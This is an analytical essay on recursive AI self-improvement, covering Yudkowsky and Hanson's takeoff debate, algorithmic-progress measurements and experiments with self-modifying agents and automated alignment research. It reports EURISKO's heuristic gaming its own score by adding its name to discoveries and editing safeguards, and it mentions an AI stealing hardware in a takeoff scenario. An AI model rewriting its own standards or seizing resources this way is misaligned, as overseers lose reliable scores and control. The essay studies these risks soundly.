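The self-optimizing compiler would be much more capable than the ordinary compiler described above, because it would understand what programs do. Even so, Yudkowsky expected the AI to get stuck two stages later, at Aicore Three. He thought that access to its own code gave an AI the raw material for a takeoff, but that it also needed a "fundamental spark of creativity".

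He expected that spark from Elisson, but his argument is thin. He wrote that full self-understanding is "only a short step" from self-invention. An AI could in theory find any innovation by searching all possible designs, so he thought that an AI that understood searching should be able to innovate in practice. But a search that is possible in theory may take longer than the age of the universe, and engineers can know every line of a program and still not know how to design a better one. Understanding the old parts should help the AI rule out many bad designs, but it would still have to come up with a good one.

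Yudkowsky's later plan for general intelligence and seed AI, described in the post *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), had three broad stages. The AI would first modify itself without intelligence, then use general intelligence to understand and rewrite its own design. Finally, it would raise its skills to human level, acquire more hardware, or both. While the programmers worked through the early milestones, heuristics like EURISKO's would keep improving one another, "grinding away in the background". The program would tune itself while people worked on adding the next ability.

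The post also describes a small test of invention. The programmers would write symbols for "three", "four" and "number" by hand, then delete "three" and see whether the AI could form it again. A program that only tuned its existing symbols would fail this test. The programmers would carefully set up the first attempt in advance, and later put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was obvious and useful and let it form the concept without a script.

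By then Yudkowsky was less sure that an AI had to understand its architecture first. He still thought a takeoff would probably begin only after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence, though well before it equalled a person. But he warned that, for safety, people should assume it could begin in either of the earlier stages. He believed he knew how to build many things sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know which were necessary.

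### Can new parts appear without understanding?

Evolution is the clearest counterexample to any strict version of Yudkowsky's distinction. It produced the visual cortex, his own example of what a specialized module can do, without understanding anything. He also compared an AI's long search for a way out of a stall to evolution, which can stand still for ages and then change quickly. So new abilities can't require an understanding of architecture. It is more accurate to say that such an understanding makes them much easier to find.

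Small changes can also add up to a new design, without any step requiring a plan for the final result. Lenat gave EURISKO a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most of the human players entered. The game's designers had also used a computer model and concluded that about twenty huge ships would be best. EURISKO found that more ships did better, then that more armour did better, and so on, until it had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

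The program also kept some useful designs that nobody had planned. In one battle, a badly designed fleet avoided complete defeat because its tiny lifeboat was too agile for any enemy weapon to hit. EURISKO made a rule that every fleet should include such a ship. It then searched for something that could destroy one, and found a slow, unarmoured ship with one enormous gun.

The slots are a closer parallel to a program's own architecture. Lenat noticed that many heuristics ended by printing something, so he moved those commands into a slot of their own. Many such changes eventually replaced the two big blocks of code that had made up each heuristic. EURISKO later made similar changes itself. When its descriptions of circuits had too many entries under "Parts", it replaced that slot with separate ones for gates, wires and other components. This changed how the program organized its knowledge,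 but Lenat had begun the process, and the control loop stayed the same. Today's agents that edit their own code are a better test of whether such changes can go further.

A program can also benefit from limited knowledge of its architecture. Lenat had EURISKO simulate evolving animals, which hardly improved when their mutations were random. They improved quickly once the program had learned which changes tended to go together. One animal gained thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat did not claim that real evolution works this way. But knowing which changes go together avoids the 100 million attempts in the earlier example, and it doesn't require understanding how the whole animal works.

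The search still needs a reliable way to judge what it finds. One of EURISKO's first new heuristics soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit any safeguard he wrote, so he had to stop them from editing a small part of the program. A program that can rewrite its own standards may improve its score without improving anything else. In the war game, a simulated battle gave a fairly clear result, but a new module for general intelligence would have no such obvious test.

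Blind search also gets less far when useful designs are rarer. Lenat reported that about one in 500 plausible circuit devices was interesting, and he thought a rate of one in a billion would have been hopeless for the computers of the 1980s. At one test a minute, testing 500 candidates would take a little over eight hours, and testing a billion would take about 1,900 years. A machine a million times as fast could test the billion in 17 hours.

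## Does progress come from a few breakthroughs or many small improvements?

Yudkowsky's forecast of long stalls and sudden jumps depends on a few advances mattering far more than the rest. If AI progress is instead the sum of thousands of small gains, one missing idea shouldn't stall a program for long, and one discovery shouldn't put it far ahead of its rivals. Robin Hanson raised this objection with Yudkowsky in September 1998, and they were still arguing about it ten years later.

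### Big wins in evolution and in AI

On 8 September, Hanson answered the extracts Yudkowsky had posted the day before. He wrote that humans have long been making themselves more intelligent, at least if intelligence includes everything a person knows and can do. He drew three lessons. Smarter people can make any given improvement more easily, but they have already made the easy ones. The whole world economy improves together, rather than one creature improving itself alone. And because big, easy wins are very rare, growth comes mainly from accumulating small improvements. He thought people who tried to write AI programs had learned much the same.

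Yudkowsky accepted this for human genetic evolution, but only for the past 50,000 years. Over longer periods he saw punctuated equilibrium, in which species barely change for ages and then change quickly. His example was the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. He thought the history of AI looked similar, with "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". The five wins he named were the speech-understanding program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and EURISKO. But he allowed that a field can improve slowly when its principles are right and computers are still too weak, as he thought had happened in speech recognition.

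Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity* that if half a dozen insights made up most of AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. That is plainly false, so he concluded that the field depends on many little insights that take years to absorb. He added that Lenat had drawn the same lesson from EURISKO. Evolution's breakthroughs also seemed to have raised the rate of growth, not the level reached, since the number of Cro-Magnons did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years.

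That evening, Yudkowsky wrote the page. One entry described neural networks as a way to capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He compared such entries to general relativity, whose central insight fits in two sentences but takes years to understand. The page answers only part of Hanson's test, because an insight can be decisive and still be useless to someone who lacks the surrounding knowledge, and Hanson was talking about that knowledge. Neural networks did become the basis of present AI, but only after many more years, during which computers grew larger and researchers added minor inventions.

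Yudkowsky also cited new work by the biologist Allen Orr, who had calculated that the sizes of the mutations behind an adaptation follow an exponential curve, with a few large ones and many small ones. On such a curve, the largest tenth of the changes supplies about a third of the total gain and the smallest half supplies about 15 percent, so the result doesn't strongly support either side.

### A list of ideas

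By 24 September, in a thread called "AI big wins", Hanson had restated Yudkowsky's model as three functions for how fast an AI could raise its power, its optimization or its intelligence if it worked on that alone. He then asked why a breakthrough was plausible. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Fwd: AI big wins* that if intelligence rises with technology, technology should speed up so sharply that it reaches infinity at a finite date.

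Hanson objected that calling an equation more realistic is not an argument for it, and that even this equation could allow centuries of slow growth. His second point is mathematically correct. If technology starts at level 0 and grows at a rate of a·e^(bT) when its level is T, it reaches infinity after 1/(ab) years. That is one year if a and b are both 1, and 500 years if a is 0.01 and b is 0.2.

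The next day Hanson put the question much better. Suppose an AI keeps a list of ideas for optimizing itself, with some indication of which are promising, and each idea either fails or makes the AI 10 percent better. As the AI improves, it can test and implement any given idea faster. But it tries the best ideas first, so it has to test more and more of them before one works, and the ones that work take more effort to implement. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the problems get harder.

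A small calculation shows what the answer depends on. Leave out the effort of implementation, and suppose that the first success takes ten days and each success makes testing 10 percent faster. If each success also means that the AI must test 10 percent more ideas to find the next one, the two effects cancel, and successes keep arriving every ten days. This is steady exponential growth, the kind Hanson saw in the economy. A small change in either direction makes a great difference:

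| Extra ideas to test after each success | Time to 50 successes | Time to 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 199 days | 218 days |
| 10 percent | 500 days | 1,000 days |
| 15 percent | 5 years | 51 years |

The AI ends up 117 times better after 50 successes, and about 13,800 times better after 100, whichever row applies. Only the time differs.

Yudkowsky welcomed the argument and agreed that a mind at a fixed level of intelligence would have a burst of ideas and then level off. But he thought the sequence of levels mattered more. He pictured a climber on a ladder whose arms grow longer with each rung, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the climber can't reach the next rung after a few tries, further tries will almost certainly fail too, and the climber stays there until a person helps.

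He also explained why a society would progress more steadily than a single AI. Physics has many competent researchers and an occasional genius, so the field eventually gets past every obstacle, and its breakthroughs don't keep compounding. If all physicists had the same ability, they would be stuck until they all became Newtons, then stuck again until they all became Einsteins. He admitted that an AI's intelligence would not really be so uniform.

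Hanson replied that the same argument applied to changes in an AI's architecture, because programmers also keep a list of possible changes and try the best ones first. Yudkowsky then said the key assumption was that a big enough gain in intelligence gives the AI a new list of ideas. An AI that gets no new list has stalled.

This assumption strongly affects the result. In the 15 percent case above, if the AI gets a new list as good as the original after its 50th success, when it works 117 times as fast, the next 50 successes take 15 days instead of 46 years, and the 50 after that take about three hours. Even a much worse list can help, because by then the old one requires about 1,080 times as much testing per success as it did at the start. A new list that requires less than that will speed the AI up, and if it requires less than 117 times as much, successes will come faster than they did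 at the start. Progress therefore speeds up if greater ability brings in good new ideas faster than the AI uses up the old ones. Modern estimates of r, the returns to software research, are attempts to measure this balance.

Hanson answered that other kinds of learning also add to their lists of possible improvements, yet growth in those fields has rarely been faster than exponential. He reasonably asked for an argument that AI would be different. New lists have been common in the past, but they have usually offered too little improvement to make growth explode.

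### Who makes the gains?

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the debate in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. By then they disagreed more about where the gains would occur than about how large they would be. Hanson doubted that one small project could find improvements worth more than those of the rest of the world combined. In "Shared AI Wins", he argued that AI builders would settle on common designs, so a gain made by one would spread to the others. Yudkowsky thought that AIs built in different ways would have trouble exchanging what they had learned, so a leading project could keep its advantage.

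The size of an improvement doesn't determine how quickly others copy it or whether one system pulls ahead. A field can advance by rare breakthroughs that every laboratory copies within a year. One closed system could pull ahead through thousands of small improvements if it found them faster than everyone else.

In 2008 Yudkowsky also answered Hanson's request, building on his earlier point that people can't redesign their own brains. He returned to this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Agriculture, science and computers had all brought compound returns, he argued, but people couldn't use those returns to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He concluded that because an AI could make equivalent changes to itself, its growth curve should rise well above the human one.

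The 2013 work also describes what each side would have to believe. In the case Yudkowsky called a "fizzle", an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gains only the logarithm of w, so adding that gain to the original investment barely helps. If w is 100, the first gain is 4.61, the natural logarithm of 100. Reinvesting it raises the gain to 4.65, and further rounds leave it there. In this case, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy.

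He called the middle case "combustion" and said it was roughly Hanson's view, though Hanson had not confirmed this. In this case, AI joins a world economy that is already growing exponentially and gradually speeds it up, because no single agent contributes more than a tiny share of progress. In the "explosion", an AI quickly reinvests its gains in better software, or in buying or stealing hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

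Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence against the fizzle. Evolution did not take ten times as long to go from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to go from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence had not become exponentially harder to find. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It does count against a very steep rise in difficulty, but evolution and engineers search in different ways, so one could run out of improvements while the other kept finding them. The argument about unchanging brains is similarly limited, because it shows that an AI could use its gains in a new way but not how much more it would gain by doing so.

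### Hall's accountant

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote on AI and nanotechnology, made an economic case against the solitary seed AI in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He estimated that 30,000 people were working on AI and related fields, and assumed that their combined work improved AI at the pace of Moore's Law, so each person contributed an improvement of about 0.002 percent a year. An AI as productive as one such person would need roughly 35,000 years to double its own ability, even if it worked on nothing else.

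Hall argued that a self-improving AI would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. It might become better at designing chips, but so would Intel, and buying them would remain the better choice. An AI that tried to improve alone would fall steadily further behind the market. Hall claimed that this conclusion would hold even with a hundredth as many researchers.

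Most of this follows from the assumption that the AI is worth one human researcher. Hall defended that assumption by arguing that the hard part of programming is conceptual design, which requires the full range of human abilities. He thought people who predict an overnight takeoff assume that the AI starts as a superhuman programmer. This is a good criticism of a fast takeoff, but it is also consistent with Yudkowsky's belief that a seed AI would get stuck on design.

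But software is easy to copy. In Hall's second example, the 30,000 researchers give up their jobs to 30,000 copies of their AI and spend their salaries on running the copies. As hardware gets cheaper and the AIs improve their own code, the workforce grows to the equivalent of about 5 billion people in ten years, more than tripling every year. Hall considered this an upper limit, but it is still extremely fast. His argument therefore favours a large population of trading AIs over one that works alone, but gives little reason to expect slow progress overall. Also, an AI can buy only the improvements that other people are willing to sell.

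### What machine learning has measured

At first sight, the record suggests that progress comes from many small improvements. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In many of these areas, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware had. The gains tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over time, although the data were often noisy.

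However, a smooth curve can hide a large jump. By an earlier estimate, the calculation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions responsible. They first took a small transformer, the network design behind present language models, and replaced its parts with older versions one at a time. Most of the newer parts cut the calculation needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains, including the one from the transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold.

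They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the curves gave a 77-fold advantage at the scale of 2017 and a 352-fold advantage at the scale of 2023.

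| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72 percent |
| Better balance between network size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16 percent |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12 percent |

The gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. Each gain's share of that total is based on its logarithm, so two tenfold gains count equally towards a hundredfold one. On this evidence, Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the size of the improvements. Two changes supplied 88 percent of the gain Gundlach and colleagues could account for, and still supplied most of it when the team varied the difference between the two curves by 25 percent in either direction.

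The same results explain why progress looked so smooth. A series of modern transformers trained on ever more computing power seems to gain 63 percent in efficiency a year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing after a single doubling when compared with an ordinary transformer. People made one large discovery, and its benefits appeared gradually as computing power grew. Yudkowsky's exception for speech recognition, where the principles were sound but machines were still too weak to exploit them, describes most of this period.

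In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho mostly accepted that scale matters, but pointed out that the team got its figures by extending its curves across five orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the results, which put the transformer's advantage in 2017 at 91-fold instead of the later 77-fold. Forethought also thinks the team underrated mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The team counted them as a fixed doubling, but two other studies put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grows with scale.

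Ho's other doubt was about data, which the experiments left out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. All the recipes were for transformers, so the comparison excludes the gain from the largest breakthrough, the transformer itself. The modest gain from recipes therefore fits what Gundlach's team found for the years after 2017. But the large gain from text came from better scraping, filtering and selection, which looks more like Hanson's accumulation of small improvements.

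Measuring progress by efficiency also favours big ideas. Patel and Han think many changes to the models were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A fix of that kind may save no calculation in a small test, so an efficiency measure can miss it. Such fixes are much of what Hanson's one-page list would leave out, and someone who has only read a description of the transformer may be unable to train a large one without them.

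### Could one isolated system find them?

Large gains might help a small, separate project, because it would need only one good idea. Steven Byrnes argues roughly this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than tenfold. He takes this as some evidence that people quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. If so, a new approach might not need many years of refinement to work well. Byrnes doesn't consider the history of language models strong evidence for this, and his forecast of a sudden takeoff concerns a future kind of AI that would need little computing power or training data.

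The inventions measured so far have depended heavily on computing power, and even noticing them has required it. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger network and more text. They got the balance wrong, partly because their experiments were small. A team at DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022 with larger runs. According to Forethought, the two rules work about equally well at 10²⁰ calculations, but the 2022 rule works better above that. A system limited to smaller tests would have had little reason to prefer it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might even do worse at small scales and better at large ones, so a small laboratory would discard them.

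If computing power had stayed fixed, the inventions that were still made would also have helped less. Using the earlier figures, Forethought puts the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with the actual growth in computing power, but 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ calculations. Efficiency would then have taken about 13 months to double instead of about 7, and most of that slower progress comes from the transformer. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's abilities only as far as its training compute can support them. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms would bring little benefit until more machines were added.

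In 1998, Yudkowsky expected a more intelligent AI to produce its own new list of ideas. Forethought suggests that larger machines have been opening up new lists by making ideas useful that weren't before. If so, an isolated AI on one computer would be more likely to stall, but a system with far more computing power than today's might find a richer list than any in the past.

A system also depends on the rest of the world for data. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same crawl of the web, a finite stock of text written by people. An isolated AI could add to that stock only by generating its own text, and they did not test whether that works. The AI could still get better at choosing from the stock. Patel and Han credit the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that much of the past progress in data is the kind that automated researchers could make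 by training models on different selections and keeping whichever works best.

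## Do present AI systems design new parts for themselves or only tune existing ones?

Researchers have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves, and AI companies have used language models to work on the code and training methods for new models. These are the closest existing tests of Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving program runs out of improvements before it can design new modules. The meaning of each result depends on what the system could change, what people kept fixed, how much the system improved, and whether the gains levelled off.

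### Agents that edit their own code

A language model only produces text. To fix a bug or run an experiment, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary code that sends the model instructions, gives it tools such as a file editor, and controls what happens to its answers. Developers call the combination an agent. A scaffold can be a few files of readable code, which a program can edit in minutes, while changing the model itself requires more training. Most self-modification experiments therefore change only the scaffold.

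In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program called the seed improver. It takes a piece of code and a way to score it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the seed improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for a separate task, finding a hidden rule from examples with some wrong labels. People chose the task, the scoring and the number of calls to the model, and the model itself stayed the same.

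With GPT-4 as the language model, average scores rose over one to three rounds. An improver from the fourth round also beat the seed improver on five problems it had never worked on. It scored 75.1 percent on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, compared with 21.2 percent for the seed. The gain on an assignment problem was much smaller, from 20.6 to 22.1. Individual runs did not always improve from round to round, partly because a program that is good at improving other code may be poor at improving itself.

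GPT-4 did more than tune the old code. The seed requested one batch of candidates and stopped, while some later improvers kept a list of the best attempts and developed several at once, or tried bold changes first and more cautious ones as the budget ran out. These are new parts in the sense used here, but they are also textbook search methods that were presumably in GPT-4's training data. This program therefore started with a great deal of outside help, whereas EURISKO had no such library of methods to draw on.

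The same experiment went badly with weaker models. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3 percent, and average performance fell. Both models were allowed to change the same code, so the difference must come from their ability.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. It replaces the proof with a test. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each iteration, an agent reads logs of its failures, proposes a feature and writes it into its code. The new version is then tested on coding tasks and joins an archive if it can still edit code. Later iterations modify agents from this archive, which keeps weak versions too because one may lead to a better agent.

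A run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, from 20 to 50 percent. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change. People also wrote the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, and the step that turned failure logs into instructions for the next change.

Some of the changes were minor optimizations, such as an editor that could replace a few words instead of a whole file. Others were new parts. The final agent made several attempts at each task and, unlike the first agent, could consider its earlier attempts when making a new one and used a separate call to a model to pick the best.

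Zhang and colleagues then put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into both agents. The first agent solved 19 percent of 200 tasks and the evolved one 59.5 percent, so the newer model improved results on this test only when it had the extra parts. However, the researchers had deliberately kept the first agent simple, and the evolved one only matched the best open-source scaffold that people had written and the SWE-bench team had checked, so much of the gain may have come from catching up with existing human designs.

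The clearest sign of a stall comes from a control run in which the first agent made all the changes and never received any of the improvements. Its early gains quickly tapered off. The full system did better because each improved agent could make the next change. Zhang and colleagues left open what a longer run would achieve, so it is unknown whether the full system would also have levelled off, but they thought the underlying model limited it.

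### An agent that edits its own way of improving

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed one of those restrictions by making the code that decides what to change part of the program, so that it can rewrite itself. The underlying models stayed frozen, people still set the tests, and in the main experiments people also fixed the rule for choosing parents.

| System and test | First agent | Best agent | Iterations |
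|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 80 |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | 80 |
| Hyperagents, predicting which papers a conference accepted | 0% | 71.0% | 100 |
| Hyperagents, designing rewards for a simulated robot | 6.0% | 37.2% | 100 |

On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages, the hyperagents' added freedom brought no clear advantage. The benefits appeared outside coding. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero on both the paper and robot tasks until people adapted it by hand, after which it scored 59 percent on papers and 34.8 percent on the robot task. The hyperagents scored slightly higher without such help, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their starting score of zero on papers is misleading because the first agent failed to give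 its answers in the required format, and some of the early improvement came from learning to do so.

The hyperagents built themselves a persistent memory and a way to track their own performance. The memory counts as a new module, and nobody asked for it. The additions also made later changes better. To test this, the team took improvers that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots and had them produce agents to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver could make 50 new agents but could no longer change itself. The original improver's typical gain was zero, while the transferred ones produced large gains. Nearly all of the benefit came from the code that makes improvements rather than the code that solves tasks.

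This is an advance on EURISKO, which introduced bugs every time it edited its own control loop. It also counts against a strict reading of Yudkowsky's claim, since these programs did more than optimize their optimizers. The result is still far from showing a gain ratio above 1, which would require a series of improvers, each finding larger improvements than the one before. Zhang and colleagues found signs that gains from one run carry over into the next, but say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

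Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, deals with the problem that Zelikman's team had noticed. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that an agent's test score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement, so this system judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform. In terms of the gain ratio, it tries to select for k instead of current ability. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that it solved 56.7 percent of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and that a later system by Liu and colleagues solved 78.3 percent of the same set. But the underlying models differ, so the higher score may owe more to a better model than to better self-modification.

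A rising score on one benchmark doesn't prove that an agent's new parts are generally useful. Making several attempts at each task and choosing the best uses more computing power, and an agent might do as well by using that power without redesigning anything. *Dalek* (2026) cites an experiment in which, with equal feedback and equal budgets for running the model, evolved scaffolds did not consistently beat the simpler method and did not carry over well to new tasks. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several studies in which a scaffold tuned on one set of tasks was only partly useful on others. New parts are sometimes generally useful, though. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which it had never seen, against 14.2 percent for the first agent.

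### Faster code for building AI

The systems above improve their scaffolds. Others speed up model training, which could eventually give them better models to run on.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests every version automatically and builds on the ones that score best. People choose the program and write the test. One such program was a kernel (a small routine that does heavy calculation on a chip) that Google used to train its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into pieces. According to Google DeepMind, this made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

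Those two figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast version would have saved little more than 5 percent. The improvement is a minor optimization in the strict sense. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it is helping to improve the training of the models it depends on. But a 1 percent saving in training time does very little to help the next version find a larger one, and Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and the feedback as taking months.

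Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models, with much more dramatic results. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model can rewrite, run and time the code any number of times. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

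Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold gain as a speed-up of real training, because the figure depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains. Comparing models on the same code is more informative, and it shows a steep rise with no sign of levelling off yet. The skill being measured is exactly the one that the imaginary program with the reader, rewriter and tester had. The correctness checks serve as the tester, and they settle in advance what the code is for. Some of the 52-fold gain may come from thorough redesign, but the test can't show whether Claude would have known what to build without the checks. The rise from 3 to 52 also came from a series of new models, which Anthropic's staff trained with growing help from the earlier ones, rather than from any one system improving itself.

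### Inventing a training method

New training methods also count as modules in present systems. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that agents built on Claude had worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the percentage of a performance gap that they closed, where 0 percent matches the weak supervisor and 100 percent matches the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

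In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the approach on ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write the code, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score. The agents could use any training objective, but people chose the faults and the tests, and banned the agents from copying answers from a stronger model.

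Scores rose steadily for all ten faults, and the best methods also worked on larger models and on a test that the agents had never seen. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The small models' scores for following instructions also fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for damage to other abilities still passed these methods because its margin of error was wide enough to include drops of that size.

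Across 1,601 proposals, the agents mostly addressed each fault with the approach that already dominated the literature. For sycophancy, 98 percent of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a method used in a 2023 paper. Over a run, the proposals became more complicated and slightly less varied while scores kept rising. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4 percent. The agents seem to have been skilfully tuning borrowed ideas, though the comparison with and without the survey used only one run of each.

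But the lack of variety in the main runs was partly the agents' default behavior, which a simple rule could change. The team ran two more searches in which a language model rejected any proposal that was not novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The more novel methods matched or beat the others on the scores the agents were working to raise. In separate simulated conversations, they did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

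In these experiments, Claude changed the weights of other models, never its own. Making a small model safer does not make Claude a better researcher, so success in one round does not help with the next. In a test that came closer to a closed loop, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the Opus model's alignment score reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. In this test, Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not propose new training methods.

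### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research tasks without an automatic score. They chose the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for running experiments, and full access to the web. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

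They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents could do the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the work went wrong once those hypotheses failed.

One of the two questions was very close to designing a module. The agent had to devise a detector that would flag when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small tests. With about 110 hours left, it concluded that no such detector could exist and never tried a different approach. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this inference "a huge leap". The agent could have used copies of itself that knew nothing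 of the failed attempts to start afresh, but it rarely did, and it finished with 59 percent of its model budget unspent.

The agents also received criticism from separate AI reviewers, which read the drafts and raised many of the same objections that the authors later did. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A second attempt at the detector question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, had similar results, although that agent found real data to test on and spent all its money in two days.

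Kirgis and colleagues also tested self-improvement directly by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of their pilot runs and asking it to improve the scaffold. It drew broad conclusions from a single run and changed rules throughout without fixing the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine succeeded at nearly the same job, but it had 80 rounds of automatic scoring to sort good changes from bad ones. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may have contributed to the failure.

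Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The project's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These facts limit how far the result extends to other kinds of research, but they don't make the papers look better, since the reviewers' main complaints concerned plain faults such as hand-picked data and conclusions that did not follow. The team also does not know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions.

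### Lack of ability or lack of permission?

None of the self-modifying agents in these experiments could retrain its own underlying model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers left this out because it would take too much computing power. If each of its 80 consecutive iterations had required a month of training, the run would have lasted nearly seven years. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a frozen model plausibly limits how far an agent can ultimately improve, and that unlimited self-improvement would need changes to the weights or the architecture, along with tests that develop as the system does. It also cautions that a frozen model doesn't prove that progress will soon level off. If one of these agents did level off, that would be very weak evidence about what it could do with its own training code.

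In some cases, changing the rules was enough to produce something new. Hyperagents improved their method of self-improvement once they were allowed to edit it, and Chen's agents became more original once a rule required it. Other failures are harder to attribute to the rules. GPT-3.5 usually made the seed improver worse even though it had the same freedom as GPT-4, and Kirgis's agents had the money, the tools and several days to try another idea.

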